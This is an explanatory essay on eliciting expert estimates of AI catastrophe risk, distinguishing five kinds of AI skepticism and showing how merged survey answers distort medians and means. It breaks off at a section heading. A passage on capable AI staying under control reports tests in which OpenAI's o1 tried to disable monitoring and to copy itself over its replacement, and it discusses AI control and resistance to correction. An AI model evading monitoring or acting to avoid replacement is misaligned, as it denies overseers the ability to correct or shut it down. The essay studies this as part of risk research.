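# Separating distinct kinds of AI skepticism when eliciting expert risk judgments

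## How expert estimates of AI risk are collected and used

Expert elicitation uses a set procedure to obtain people's judgments about something uncertain, usually as probabilities. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have used it to ask how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. The answers range from about zero to near certainty.

People who estimate AI risk as near zero are often called "AI skeptics", though their reasons may differ widely. Some think a computer can never be truly intelligent. Some expect powerful AI only in the distant future, while others expect it soon but think people will keep it under control. Others object that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is doing now. Most surveys record the probability but not the belief behind it.

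### Why anyone asks for guesses

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the record of past accidents. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, and human extinction could never produce one because no one would survive to record it. Explicit models cover the part of the question about when AI will reach human level, but they disagree so widely that a lot is left to judgment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists several models whose middle estimates range from 2052 to beyond the year 3000.

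Environmental policy also sometimes has to be made before the evidence is conclusive. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls elicitation one of the only options in that situation. *We're only in it for the knowledge?*, a paper on environmental health, lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US Environmental Protection Agency among the bodies that have used it.

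An expert's probability estimate measures a degree of belief, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains, and the expert should revise it when new information comes in. An expert who gives an event a 1 percent probability expects it about as much as drawing the only red ball from a bag of 100.

Katja Grace, who leads the largest series of surveys, defends collecting such beliefs about AI in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on her methods (October 2025). She argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides whether to rush or regulate a technology relies on some view of the future, whether or not it states that view. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unacknowledged guess. She also says the figures are rough and should more often prompt closer study than settle a decision.

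M. Granger Morgan, who works on engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, is more cautious, and in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* he warns against treating the method as a cheap alternative to doing the science. In a related paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, he distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. AI catastrophe may well be a topic on which nobody does. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts its chance at 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, as Scribner reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

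### From many answers to one number

A careful elicitation takes several rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) used the IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first studies the background material, makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons for it. The organizers collate these estimates, identify where the experts disagree most and steer a group discussion toward those points. Every expert then receives a summary of the discussion and gives a second estimate.

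Large surveys require much less of each expert. A respondent to Grace's survey spends about 15 minutes answering a random selection of the questions, and respondents don't discuss their answers with each other. This format makes it practical to collect thousands of answers, but it leaves most of the respondents' reasons unrecorded, whereas the IDEA protocol collects reasons from the start.

Either way the last step produces an aggregate: one number, such as a median or a mean, that stands for many people's answers. (Some studies combine whole probability distributions instead. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a single distribution for the state of expert opinion as the goal of any elicitation method.)

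Suppose five experts answer 1, 1, 2, 6 and 40 percent. The median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted by size, is 2 percent. The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 10 percent. If the most worried expert had said 90 instead of 40, the mean would have doubled to 20 percent and the median would not have changed. The IDEA team summarized its first round with medians to limit the effect of outliers.

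Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the answers of AI systems with those of 1,321 AI researchers whom Grace's team had surveyed in October 2023. Both groups estimated the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers' median was 5 percent, but their mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

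The public sees little of that spread. Gizmodo reported the 5 percent figure under the headline *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, as if the researchers had agreed on it. Journalists also collect individual figures under the name "p(doom)", which Scribner defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. "Existential catastrophe" usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse, but people use the term loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, notes that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" sometimes means extinction and sometimes permanent disempowerment, but it still describes the estimates as important inputs to policy.

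Experts also give their risk estimates to public officials. At a New York City Council hearing on a package of AI bills on October 5, 2026, former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was.

### Who counts as an expert

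Organizers mostly recruit from four groups. The easiest to define is machine-learning authors, who publish research on how to build AI. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 of them, everyone it could reach who had recently published in any of six leading venues. These researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues point out that they may lack skill in forecasting. Also, only 10.3 percent said in the survey that they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

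Safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could go wrong and how to prevent it, have thought about the risks extensively, but they are self-selected, since few people build a career on a danger they consider imaginary. The reverse may happen among machine-learning researchers. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. This correlation does not show whether they would worry more if they read more, or whether they read little because they had already judged the danger implausible.

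Policy staff know how governments and militaries behave, which matters if the danger depends on whether anyone regulates in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* surveys only this group. Other studies combine policy staff with technical experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts across 37 countries. Participants needed either two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI laboratory, think tank or government AI agency, or three substantive research contributions. A civil servant and an engineer can therefore both qualify without sharing much knowledge.

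Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They are the only one of the four groups selected for forecasting accuracy. But their record comes mainly from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

Organizers would like people who understand both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur, such as biology or computer security. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that such people are scarce, and that proper elicitation is expensive even when organizers find them.

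The studies that matter most for telling skeptics apart take several forms:

- The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is Grace's series, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* brings up to its 2024 round; earlier rounds took place in 2016, 2022 and 2023.
- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk and 15 general experts on existential risk in 2022.
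- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces, sends monthly surveys to computer scientists, economists and technologists, among others.
- Surveys of beliefs and worries, Field's among them, ask AI researchers what they think about AI as well as, or in place of, the odds of disaster.
- Adversarial collaborations are joint studies by people who disagree, designed to find out why or to settle the matter.
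- Maps of disagreement set out the cruxes of a debate, meaning the questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main one.

### The two factors inside one probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one event, assuming that another event happens. Suppose a river has a 10 percent chance of flooding this spring, and a flood would have a 30 percent chance of breaking the dike. The 30 percent is conditional on a flood, so the chance that the river floods and breaks the dike is 10 percent of 30 percent, or 3 percent.

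Public statements about AI risk often mix conditional and unconditional estimates. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives some examples from September 2026 in a note to his essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if no regulation or coordinated slowdown occurs. If Williams thinks regulation likely, his overall estimate could be far below 70 percent, so these figures don't show that he is seven times as worried as Hubinger.

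Surveys deliberately ask conditional questions. One ESPAI question tells respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, and then asks how good or bad the long-run result will be. The term means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, which asked for the chance of a global catastrophe separately for slow and rapid AI progress.

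The same arithmetic works for the chance of an AI catastrophe by a given date. Call AI "capable" if it is powerful enough to threaten humanity. Then, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI) × P(catastrophe | capable AI) + P(no capable AI) × P(catastrophe | no capable AI)

Every event in the formula has the same deadline. The first factor is the chance that capable AI exists by then, and the second is the chance of catastrophe by then if it does. The product after the plus sign is the risk from weaker AI, such as a system well short of human ability that helps somebody start an epidemic. An expert who rules out human-level AI can still worry about this risk. The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds for anyone whose beliefs are consistent, whatever they think about AI.

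The factors behind an expert's total risk estimate cannot be worked out from the total alone, because many different combinations of factors give the same total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, uses a finer split into four components. The totals in its table match those that well-known experts have stated in public, but the component values are the paper's own rough guesses, only loosely based on what those experts have argued.

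In a simplified example, two invented experts, Ingrid and Omar, both answer 1 percent when a survey asks for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Both put the risk from weaker AI at zero. Ingrid thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that capable AI will exist by 2100, but a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. Two percent of 50 percent is 1 percent. Omar thinks capable AI is 80 percent likely by 2100 but expects its makers to keep it under control, so he puts the chance of catastrophe at 1.25 percent if it arrives. Eighty percent of 1.25 percent is also 1 percent.

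Omar and Ingrid appear to agree perfectly in the survey, where the median and mean are both 1 percent. But suppose a laboratory unveils a system that both accept as capable, decades before the deadline. If their other beliefs stay the same, Omar's estimate rises to 1.25 percent and Ingrid's rises to 50 percent. Evidence that safety controls fail would instead raise Omar's estimate sharply and Ingrid's very little, because she would still doubt that capable AI will be built. Asking both of them to assume capable AI would have revealed this difference. A third colleague, who believes nobody has any basis for such a number, may have entered 1 percent just to reach the next page.

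## The positions that are called AI skepticism

Ingrid, Omar and the colleague who only wanted to reach the next page all answered 1 percent, so a newspaper could call all of them AI skeptics. Even Ingrid's doubt could have two sources. She might think computers can never be intelligent, or she might think they need another couple of centuries. Most of what people call AI skepticism comes down to five beliefs:

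- The biological-requirement view is the belief that real intelligence needs living or brain-like matter, so computers will not reach it.
- The slow-progress view is the belief that AI able to threaten humanity is possible but far off.
- The overstated-risk view is the belief that very capable AI may come soon but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
- The harm critique is the belief that AI does serious damage now or soon, and that talk of extinction distracts from it.
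- The refusal to quantify is the belief that nobody has grounds for putting a probability on AI catastrophe.

Several prominent skeptics hold more than one of these.

### Whether a computer can be intelligent at all

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues for a biological requirement from how living things maintain themselves. A cell must constantly make its own parts or die. So it has a goal that nobody gave it, to stay alive, and some things around it matter for that goal. For example, a bacterium swims toward food and avoids poison. An algorithm has nothing comparable at stake. People supply its goals, directly or through training data, and anyone can store, erase and reload it without impairing it.

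He then lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence. Programmers can express reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning in formal rules, but he thinks they can't do this for common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, or finding new ways to represent what one knows. To solve a problem, a computer needs a well-defined set of possibilities to search. Somebody first has to decide which features of the world are relevant, and that decision is another problem without a well-defined set of possibilities, which creates a regress. He predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, will come out of a biological laboratory if it ever appears.

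Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reach a similar conclusion through mathematics. They argue that the only way to build an AGI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, which would require a mathematical model that predicts their behavior. They say no such model is possible for a complex system such as the brain. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and think that overturning their argument would require a discovery more far-reaching than calculus. The second edition keeps the core argument (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025).

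Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown only that the known kinds of model fail. To prove AGI impossible, they would have to rule out every other kind, and they don't. He also denies that an AGI has to emulate the brain by reproducing the steps by which it works. It could instead simulate the brain, which only requires producing the same results. Human drivers can't predict traffic perfectly either, and a self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than they do.

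Risk depends on what an AI can do, so a program that designs a deadly virus is just as dangerous if its intelligence is "mere" mimicry. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can outdo people at particular cognitive tasks. The biological-requirement view therefore lowers P(capable AI) only when combined with the belief that threatening humanity takes the kind of intelligence computers lack. Jaeger seems to hold that belief too, since he thinks algorithms will continue to rely on people for any effect on the physical world.

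The view would be hard to defend if a computer system chose worthwhile problems for itself in a messy setting and reframed them when they turned out to be badly posed. If a defender called this mimicry too, and would say the same of any behavior, the claim would no longer be about what machines can do, and it would give no reason for a low risk estimate.

This view is easily confused with the claim that computers cannot be conscious. Seth uses much of the same biology in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He notes, for example, that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. But Seth's conclusion is about experience. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and he thinks AI systems arguably have some of it already and will surely get smarter. *From cacophony to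 hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, points out that Seth doesn't strictly need to claim that even consciousness requires biology. His case against conscious digital AI holds if computation alone is not enough to produce experience. A survey that asked whether machines can have minds might well group Seth with Jaeger, though they disagree about whether machines can be intelligent.

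### Possible, but a long way off

People with the slow-progress view think capable AI is possible but that people alive today probably won't see it. *Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists their reasons. Training data may run out, costs may rise sharply, and large engineering projects tend to be harder than people expect. The most serious is that existing methods may stop improving well before they produce capable AI, so that researchers have to start over with an entirely different approach.

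The psychologist Gary Marcus is the best-known critic of existing methods. Casey Newton interviewed him for Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in December 2024. Marcus expected powerful AI to arrive, but thought it extremely unlikely that generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, would deliver it. Newton objected that making the models bigger had worked so far. Marcus answered that this trend could end, just as babies stop doubling in size every month or two.

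The claim that language models will not lead to AGI is about the method and implies no date. Someone who considers them a dead end might expect their successor in three years or in a hundred. The claim is also far weaker than the claim that AGI is impossible. Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, describes a group of cognitive scientists, including Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, who mostly doubt that more data and computing power will turn language models into AGI. Many of them are fairly optimistic about other approaches. A skeptic of language models holds the slow-progress view only if they also expect those other approaches to take a long time.

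People who disagree with Marcus usually point to his track record. He had published questions that the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and Newton reports that by 2023 GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Newton quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who describes a pattern in which a critic finds a task that supposedly takes true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critic finds another task. Marcus suspected that companies had trained the newer models on his published examples, and said that the models often still missed slight variations. His objection is a good one because anyone can test it. If new models solve fresh problems of a kind that skeptics said in advance were out of reach, memorized answers can't be the explanation, and the slow-progress view becomes less plausible.

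The view that capable AI is far off lowers P(capable AI), as the biological-requirement view does, but by an amount that depends on the deadline. People with either view may answer close to zero when asked about 2040, but someone who merely expects slow progress might be very worried about 2300. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, responds to the "too far" objection by arguing that working out how to make AI safe may take even longer than building it. That is a reason to start safety research early, but it doesn't change the estimate of when AI will arrive.

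### Capable AI that stays under control

People who hold the overstated-risk view consider very capable AI a real possibility but assign a lower P(catastrophe | capable AI). They dispute the standard argument for worry. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins this argument by claiming that superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, partly because goal-directed behavior is economically valuable and partly because training may produce it by accident. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe the later steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, since both help it reach the goal. A system far more intelligent than people could then resist their attempts to correct it.

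Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, rejects the step in the argument where AI systems seek resources and try to stay switched on. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun argues that evolution built the desire for resources and influence into humans, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. He adds that anyone brilliant enough to build a coffee-fetching robot would have to be careless to leave out obvious safeguards against it destroying everything in its way. Yampolskiy replies that research shows such drives appearing without anyone programming them in.

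A little experimental evidence counts against the idea that self-preserving behavior appears only if somebody puts it there. In a 2024 test, OpenAI gave its o1 model the impression that someone was watching it and would switch it off while it pursued its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases. In another test, it found memos about its own replacement and tried to copy itself over the newer model in 2 percent of cases. Newton, who reports these figures, adds that OpenAI had essentially given the model free rein to be devious. The tests do not show that a model could get past safeguards that people had seriously tried to make strong.

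Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton emphasize institutions more than an AI's goals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their theses, including that control without alignment is enough. Alignment means giving an AI the goals its makers intend, and control means restraining it whatever its goals are. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether restraints designed by people would hold an AI that is better than people at finding flaws in them.

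Other skeptics doubt that every step needed for disaster will happen. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, says in another passage Yampolskiy quotes that doomsday scenarios require a long sequence of events, and that a failure at any point stops it. Similarly, a commenter on the LessWrong taxonomy calculated that if each of the post's roughly 50 counterarguments has a 1 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5 percent. This assumes that the counterarguments are independent, but many are not. For example, an AI that can talk its way out of an isolated computer can probably also persuade someone to leave it switched on. The number of steps also matters less if disaster can happen in many ways, and Yampolskiy thinks it can, including by someone building a dangerous AI on purpose.

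The strongest evidence against the overstated-risk view would be a very capable system that got past serious safeguards in ordinary use and then proved hard to stop. Years of capable systems running without such an event would support the view, but less so if the danger only begins at a level of ability no system has reached yet.

People can hold these views without thinking that AI is safe. Riley says that Narayanan, Kapoor and the journalist Timothy Lee believe AI can do harm, particularly when organizations use it to predict who will commit a crime or who should get health care. They want regulation but don't expect AI to kill everyone.

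### The complaint about attention

The harm critique may not depend on how likely extinction is. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) describes the talk of superhuman AI at policy conferences as itself dangerous. Officials who hear that today's systems are six to ten years from superhuman ability may trust them now with decisions the systems are much too brittle to make. Such talk also makes the model seem responsible for a company's choices about goals and biases.

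Swoboda and colleagues turn a common form of the complaint, that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms, into an explicit argument. According to this argument, such talk is a distraction because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies keep public discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

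They find the causal claims weak. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT drew in the investment, and the faster development then made people worry more. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and others who do not share the executives' interests.

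These replies don't fully answer Salvaggio, who worries about misplaced trust rather than money or lobbying. But his evidence is mostly what he has seen at conferences and in policy discussions. Settling the matter would require measuring, for instance, whether agencies that hear more about superhuman AI go on to buy more unreliable software. If attention to extinction risk and attention to present harms turned out to rise together, that would count against the usual form of the harm critique.

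The harm critique does not by itself lower any factor in the formula. Someone could consistently put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and still think that talking about it does more harm than good. In practice, critics often also believe that catastrophe is unlikely. Melanie Mitchell told El País in April 2024 that AI was very unlikely to get out of control and destroy humanity, and that focusing on this takes attention away from what matters now. Only the first of these claims indicates what probability she would give in a survey.

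### Declining to give a number

Another commenter on the LessWrong taxonomy expects "lots of catastrophic calamities" in the next decade or two, but says that nobody can evaluate the odds of total destruction with any confidence. The commenter calls this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that there is no basis for assigning a probability. The commenter argues that nobody foresaw what language models would be able to do, and that more surprises will come from every direction. The best support for this belief is Morgan's point that on some topics nobody can make informed predictions.

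Refusing to quantify probabilities is easy to confuse with merely not giving a number. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but they describe what they consider the median outcome and make predictions so that readers can check whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Hinton, by contrast, gives a probability even though he calls such numbers wild guesses.

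Grace argues against refusing to give a probability, because governments will act on some guess whether or not they state it. A person who refuses can answer that some precautions, such as better defenses against epidemics, are worth having at almost any probability. That answer works for cheap precautions but works badly for a decision such as halting AI development, which would be reckless at one probability and obviously right at another.

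Respondents who hold this belief have no estimate for any factor, rather than a low one, so if a survey requires a number, whatever they enter is noise. The best evidence against their refusal to estimate would be a group of forecasters with a good record on AI questions that resolve ten or twenty years after the forecast, and that record will take as long to establish.

### What the results of 2026 change

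AI systems now solve mathematical research problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and they finish programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer all day. The objection that a machine can only do what people already know how to tell it to do is therefore out of date. Ada Lovelace made it in the nineteenth century, and Yampolskiy found scholars still making similar claims. Marcus's prediction, quoted by Newton, that generative AI would "soon flame out" is also out of date. But Marcus added that if generative AI did improve, it would probably be because of something other than more data and computing power, and he was right about that if the newer systems did improve that way.

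Landgrebe and Smith gave one part of their book the heading "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by December 2024, so that claim also looks weaker now. This matters to their argument because, as Rapaport notes, they treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They can still say that fluent conversation is not mastery, but then they should give readers a test of mastery that a machine could in principle pass.

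Jaeger's position holds up better. In 2023 he conceded that algorithms outperform people at intricate proofs with many steps, which he classed with chess as hard but well-defined problems. New theorems don't contradict him unless the machine also decided which question was worth asking. Salvaggio warned in October 2025 against mistaking more plausible sentences for evidence of thought. The warning is fair for chatbots, but it does not explain a proof that passes a computer check, because plausible wording does not help a proof pass.

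The slow-progress view needs the most revision. Its holders now have to say which missing ability keeps AI from threatening humanity, and why that ability will take so long to arrive. The overstated-risk view is unaffected because it already assumes capable AI. It may even gain supporters, as people who used to doubt that capable AI was coming look for another reason not to worry. Proofs and programs also don't show whether machines are conscious, whether talk of extinction distracts regulators, or whether anyone can put a probability on catastrophe.

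### Hard cases

A low P(capable AI) doesn't guarantee a low estimate of catastrophe. Suppose somebody thinks machine intelligence is impossible but fears AI weapons. She gives capable AI a 0.1 percent chance and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if it arrives. If it doesn't, she sees a 4 percent chance that weaker AI, such as swarms of unintelligent drones, causes a catastrophe. Her total is 0.1 percent of 50 percent plus 99.9 percent of 4 percent, or about 4 percent. That is close to the 5 percent median of the researchers Grace's team surveyed in 2023, although she holds the biological-requirement view in its purest form. Jaeger, a milder real example, calls superintelligence a myth but considers the regulation of narrow AI urgent.

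A person who expects AGI soon and thinks society will adapt holds the overstated-risk view. That label is enough if they think society will adapt because safeguards will work, but if their reason is that AI will improve only gradually, they also hold some of the slow-progress view. Narayanan and Kapoor are in this second position, since their theses that the AI Futures Project disputes include "speed limits" on AI progress and slow adoption of advanced AI once it exists, so it would be a mistake to put them in only one category.

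Some low answers fit none of the five beliefs. The LessWrong taxonomy cites a poll in the United Kingdom in which 61 percent of the respondents who put the risk from AI below 1 percent explained that something else would destroy civilization first. That reason lowers P(capable AI), but hardly anyone would call these people skeptics or optimists. Other people expect AI to replace humanity and don't mind. Yampolskiy mentions Hugo de Garis, who has argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. Such a person would look like a skeptic if asked how worried they are, but like one of the most concerned respondents if asked how likely the outcome is.

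### Earlier attempts to sort the skeptics

Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. One thinks AI "is fake and sucks", and the other, which includes Newton, thinks it is real and dangerous. He associated the first mostly with outside commentators and the second with people who work on AI or study it. The division fails by his own account, because he conceded that both camps think AI could go very badly. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus complained that Newton never engaged deeply with his arguments about the limits of language models.

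Riley, who calls himself an AI skeptic, answered with nine groups. Two are scientific, with cognitive science in one and neuroscience and linguistics in the other. Others cover art and literature, education, scholars of technology and oppression around Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR, "neo-Luddite" commentators, skeptics of AI doom, and technical skeptics who like to find what the systems can't do. Marcus has his own group because he fits so many of the others. Riley thinks only the neo-Luddites come close to Newton's "fake and sucks" camp. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Riley listed among the technical skeptics, wrote on his blog that the label sounded right (Willison, 2024).

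Riley's groups are a good guide to who talks to whom, but only one of them, the skeptics of doom, is united by a belief about catastrophe. In a footnote he places both LeCun and Yoshua Bengio near the cognitive scientists, because both see limits in current language models. Someone who used Riley's groups to predict risk estimates would therefore expect the two to agree, even though Bengio has written about AI going rogue as a catastrophic risk and LeCun dismisses the idea that AI would have the drives to do so.

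The LessWrong taxonomy is much closer to the formula, because it sorts people by which step in the argument for worry they reject. "Fizzlers" think superintelligence isn't coming, and "when-skeptics" are the fizzlers who think it is merely very far away. "How-skeptics" think it couldn't take over, "why-skeptics" think it wouldn't want to, and "solvabilists" think people will fix the problem in time. "Anthropociders" think a takeover would be good. The post covers only positions that imply we needn't worry about extinction, so the harm critique and the refusal to quantify don't properly fit in it.

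Yampolskiy sorts objections by subject into six classes: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The table shows roughly where each of the five beliefs fits in the three longer schemes.

| Belief | Yampolskiy | LessWrong taxonomy | Riley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-requirement view | Technical ("Superintelligence is Impossible") | Fizzlers | No group |
| Slow-progress view | Priorities ("Too Far") | When-skeptics, within fizzlers | Cognitive scientists, in part |
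| Overstated-risk view | Mostly technical ("We can Always just Turn it Off") | How-skeptics, why-skeptics, solvabilists | Skeptics of AI doom |
| Harm critique | Priorities ("Short Term AI Concerns over AGI Safety") | No group; suspicion of motives comes nearest | The DAIR scholars |
| Refusal to quantify | No class | No group | No group |

His technical class thus combines people who assign a lower P(capable AI) with people who assign a lower P(catastrophe | capable AI), which is the difference between Ingrid and Omar. His priorities class combines a forecast about dates with a complaint about what gets attention.

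These classes suit Yampolskiy's purpose, which is to refute the objections. He compares AI risk skepticism to climate change denial, attributes it to causes such as ignorance of the literature, conflicts of interest and the wrong kind of expertise, and recommends education as the remedy. He grants that skepticism about future systems is more reasonable than denying the dangers of existing ones, and he discloses that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished. But his list of the kinds of skeptics leaves out people who have read the best arguments, have nothing to gain and still disagree. A survey team that adopted the list would be recording why respondents are wrong before finding out what they believe. His term "AI safety skeptic" would also cause trouble, because he uses it for people who accept the risk and doubt that anyone can make AI safe, and they would probably give some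 of the highest risk estimates in the survey.

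## How merging the positions distorts a combined estimate

A hypothetical panel of 100 experts can show exactly what a survey loses when it combines these positions. Each panelist answers only one question, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Let *a* be P(capable AI) and *c* be P(catastrophe | capable AI), both by 2100. For simplicity, the example assumes that no panelist sees any risk from weaker AI, so each answer is *a* times *c*.

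| Position | People | *a* | *c* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-requirement view | 15 | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Slow-progress view | 30 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Overstated-risk view | 30 | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Concerned | 25 | 90% | 30% | 27% |

This example assumes that the members of each group think exactly alike, which real people never do. The biological-requirement group has a high *c* because its members think machines will never become capable enough to pose the risk but don't dispute the rest of the argument for worry.

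When the answers are sorted, the 50th and 51st are both 2 percent, so the median is 2 percent. The mean is (15 × 0.3 + 30 × 2 + 30 × 0.9 + 25 × 27) / 100, or about 7.7 percent. The 25 concerned members' answers account for 88 percent of the mean. Nobody gave an answer between 2 and 27 percent, so the mean is far from everyone's opinion.

### Why multiplying the medians fails

Suppose the organizers had asked for *a* and *c* separately and then multiplied the medians. The median *a* is 90 percent and the median *c* is 20 percent, so the product is 18 percent, which is nine times the median of the panelists' own answers.

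Different people make up the two majorities. Fifty-five panelists think capable AI is very likely, and 70 put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent or more if it arrives, but only the 25 concerned members belong to both majorities. The 18 percent combines the overstated-risk group's confidence that AI is coming with the slow-progress group's belief that it would be dangerous, and no panelist holds that pair of beliefs.

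Means do better but also miss. The mean *a* is 52.65 percent and the mean *c* is 18.3 percent, which gives about 9.6 percent instead of 7.7. Here a formula explains the gap:

mean of (*a* × *c*) = (mean *a*) × (mean *c*) + covariance of *a* and *c*

The covariance is positive if people with a high *a* also tend to have a high *c*, and negative if they tend to have a low one. On this panel it is −1.970 percentage points, and adding it to the product of the means gives the correct figure, 9.635 − 1.970 = 7.665. Medians have no comparable correction. The covariance is negative here because each kind of doubter rejects one step of the argument and more or less accepts the other. On a panel of people who worry about everything and people who worry about nothing, it would be positive, and the product of the means would be too low. So the organizers can't guess the direction of the error unless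 they know which positions their experts hold.

Morgan's slides on elicitation warn that analysts should definitely not combine experts' probability distributions if the result will go into a non-linear model. Multiplying two uncertain quantities is about the simplest such model. Analysts can avoid the problem here by multiplying each expert's own *a* and *c* before combining anything, although splitting a question can introduce other errors.

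### The same news and two different panels

Suppose that, well before 2100, a laboratory builds an AI that everyone accepts as very capable, and no panelist changes their *c*. Each panelist's answer then equals their *c*. The biological-requirement group's answer rises from 0.3 to 30 percent, the slow-progress group's from 2 to 20, and the overstated-risk group's from 0.9 to 1. The median rises from 2 to 20 percent. A newspaper might report that experts had become ten times as worried, even though none had changed their mind about how dangerous such an AI is.

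A second panel of 100 people, the trusting panel, starts with the same answers as the mixed panel: 15 say 0.3 percent, 30 say 2, 30 say 0.9 and 25 say 27. But all 75 doubters on the trusting panel think capable AI is 90 percent likely, and their answers are low only because they trust the safeguards. Dividing each answer by 0.9 gives values for *c* of about 0.33, 2.2, 1 and 30 percent. When capable AI arrives, every answer rises by only a ninth, and the median goes from 2 to about 2.2 percent.

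Some news would move the two panels' estimates in opposite directions. Suppose the new AI also behaves well for several years, so that everyone halves *c*. The mixed panel's median still rises from 2 to 10 percent, because the AI's arrival raises it more than the good behavior lowers it. The trusting panel's median falls to about 1.1 percent. The means both start at 7.7 percent, but the mixed panel's rises to about 9.2 percent and the trusting panel's falls to about 4.3 percent.

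A government with only the original 2 percent estimate would not know what to watch for. If its advisers resembled the mixed panel, it would need emergency plans that take effect once capable AI looks close. If they resembled the trusting panel, most would already expect capable AI, and the important warning sign would be the safeguards failing.

The assumption that nobody changes *c* is artificial. Someone who had believed for decades that machine intelligence was impossible might well reconsider what it could do after seeing it built. People on real panels who give forecasts under a stated assumption may likewise misjudge what they would believe if it came true.

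### Harm critics and people who won't answer

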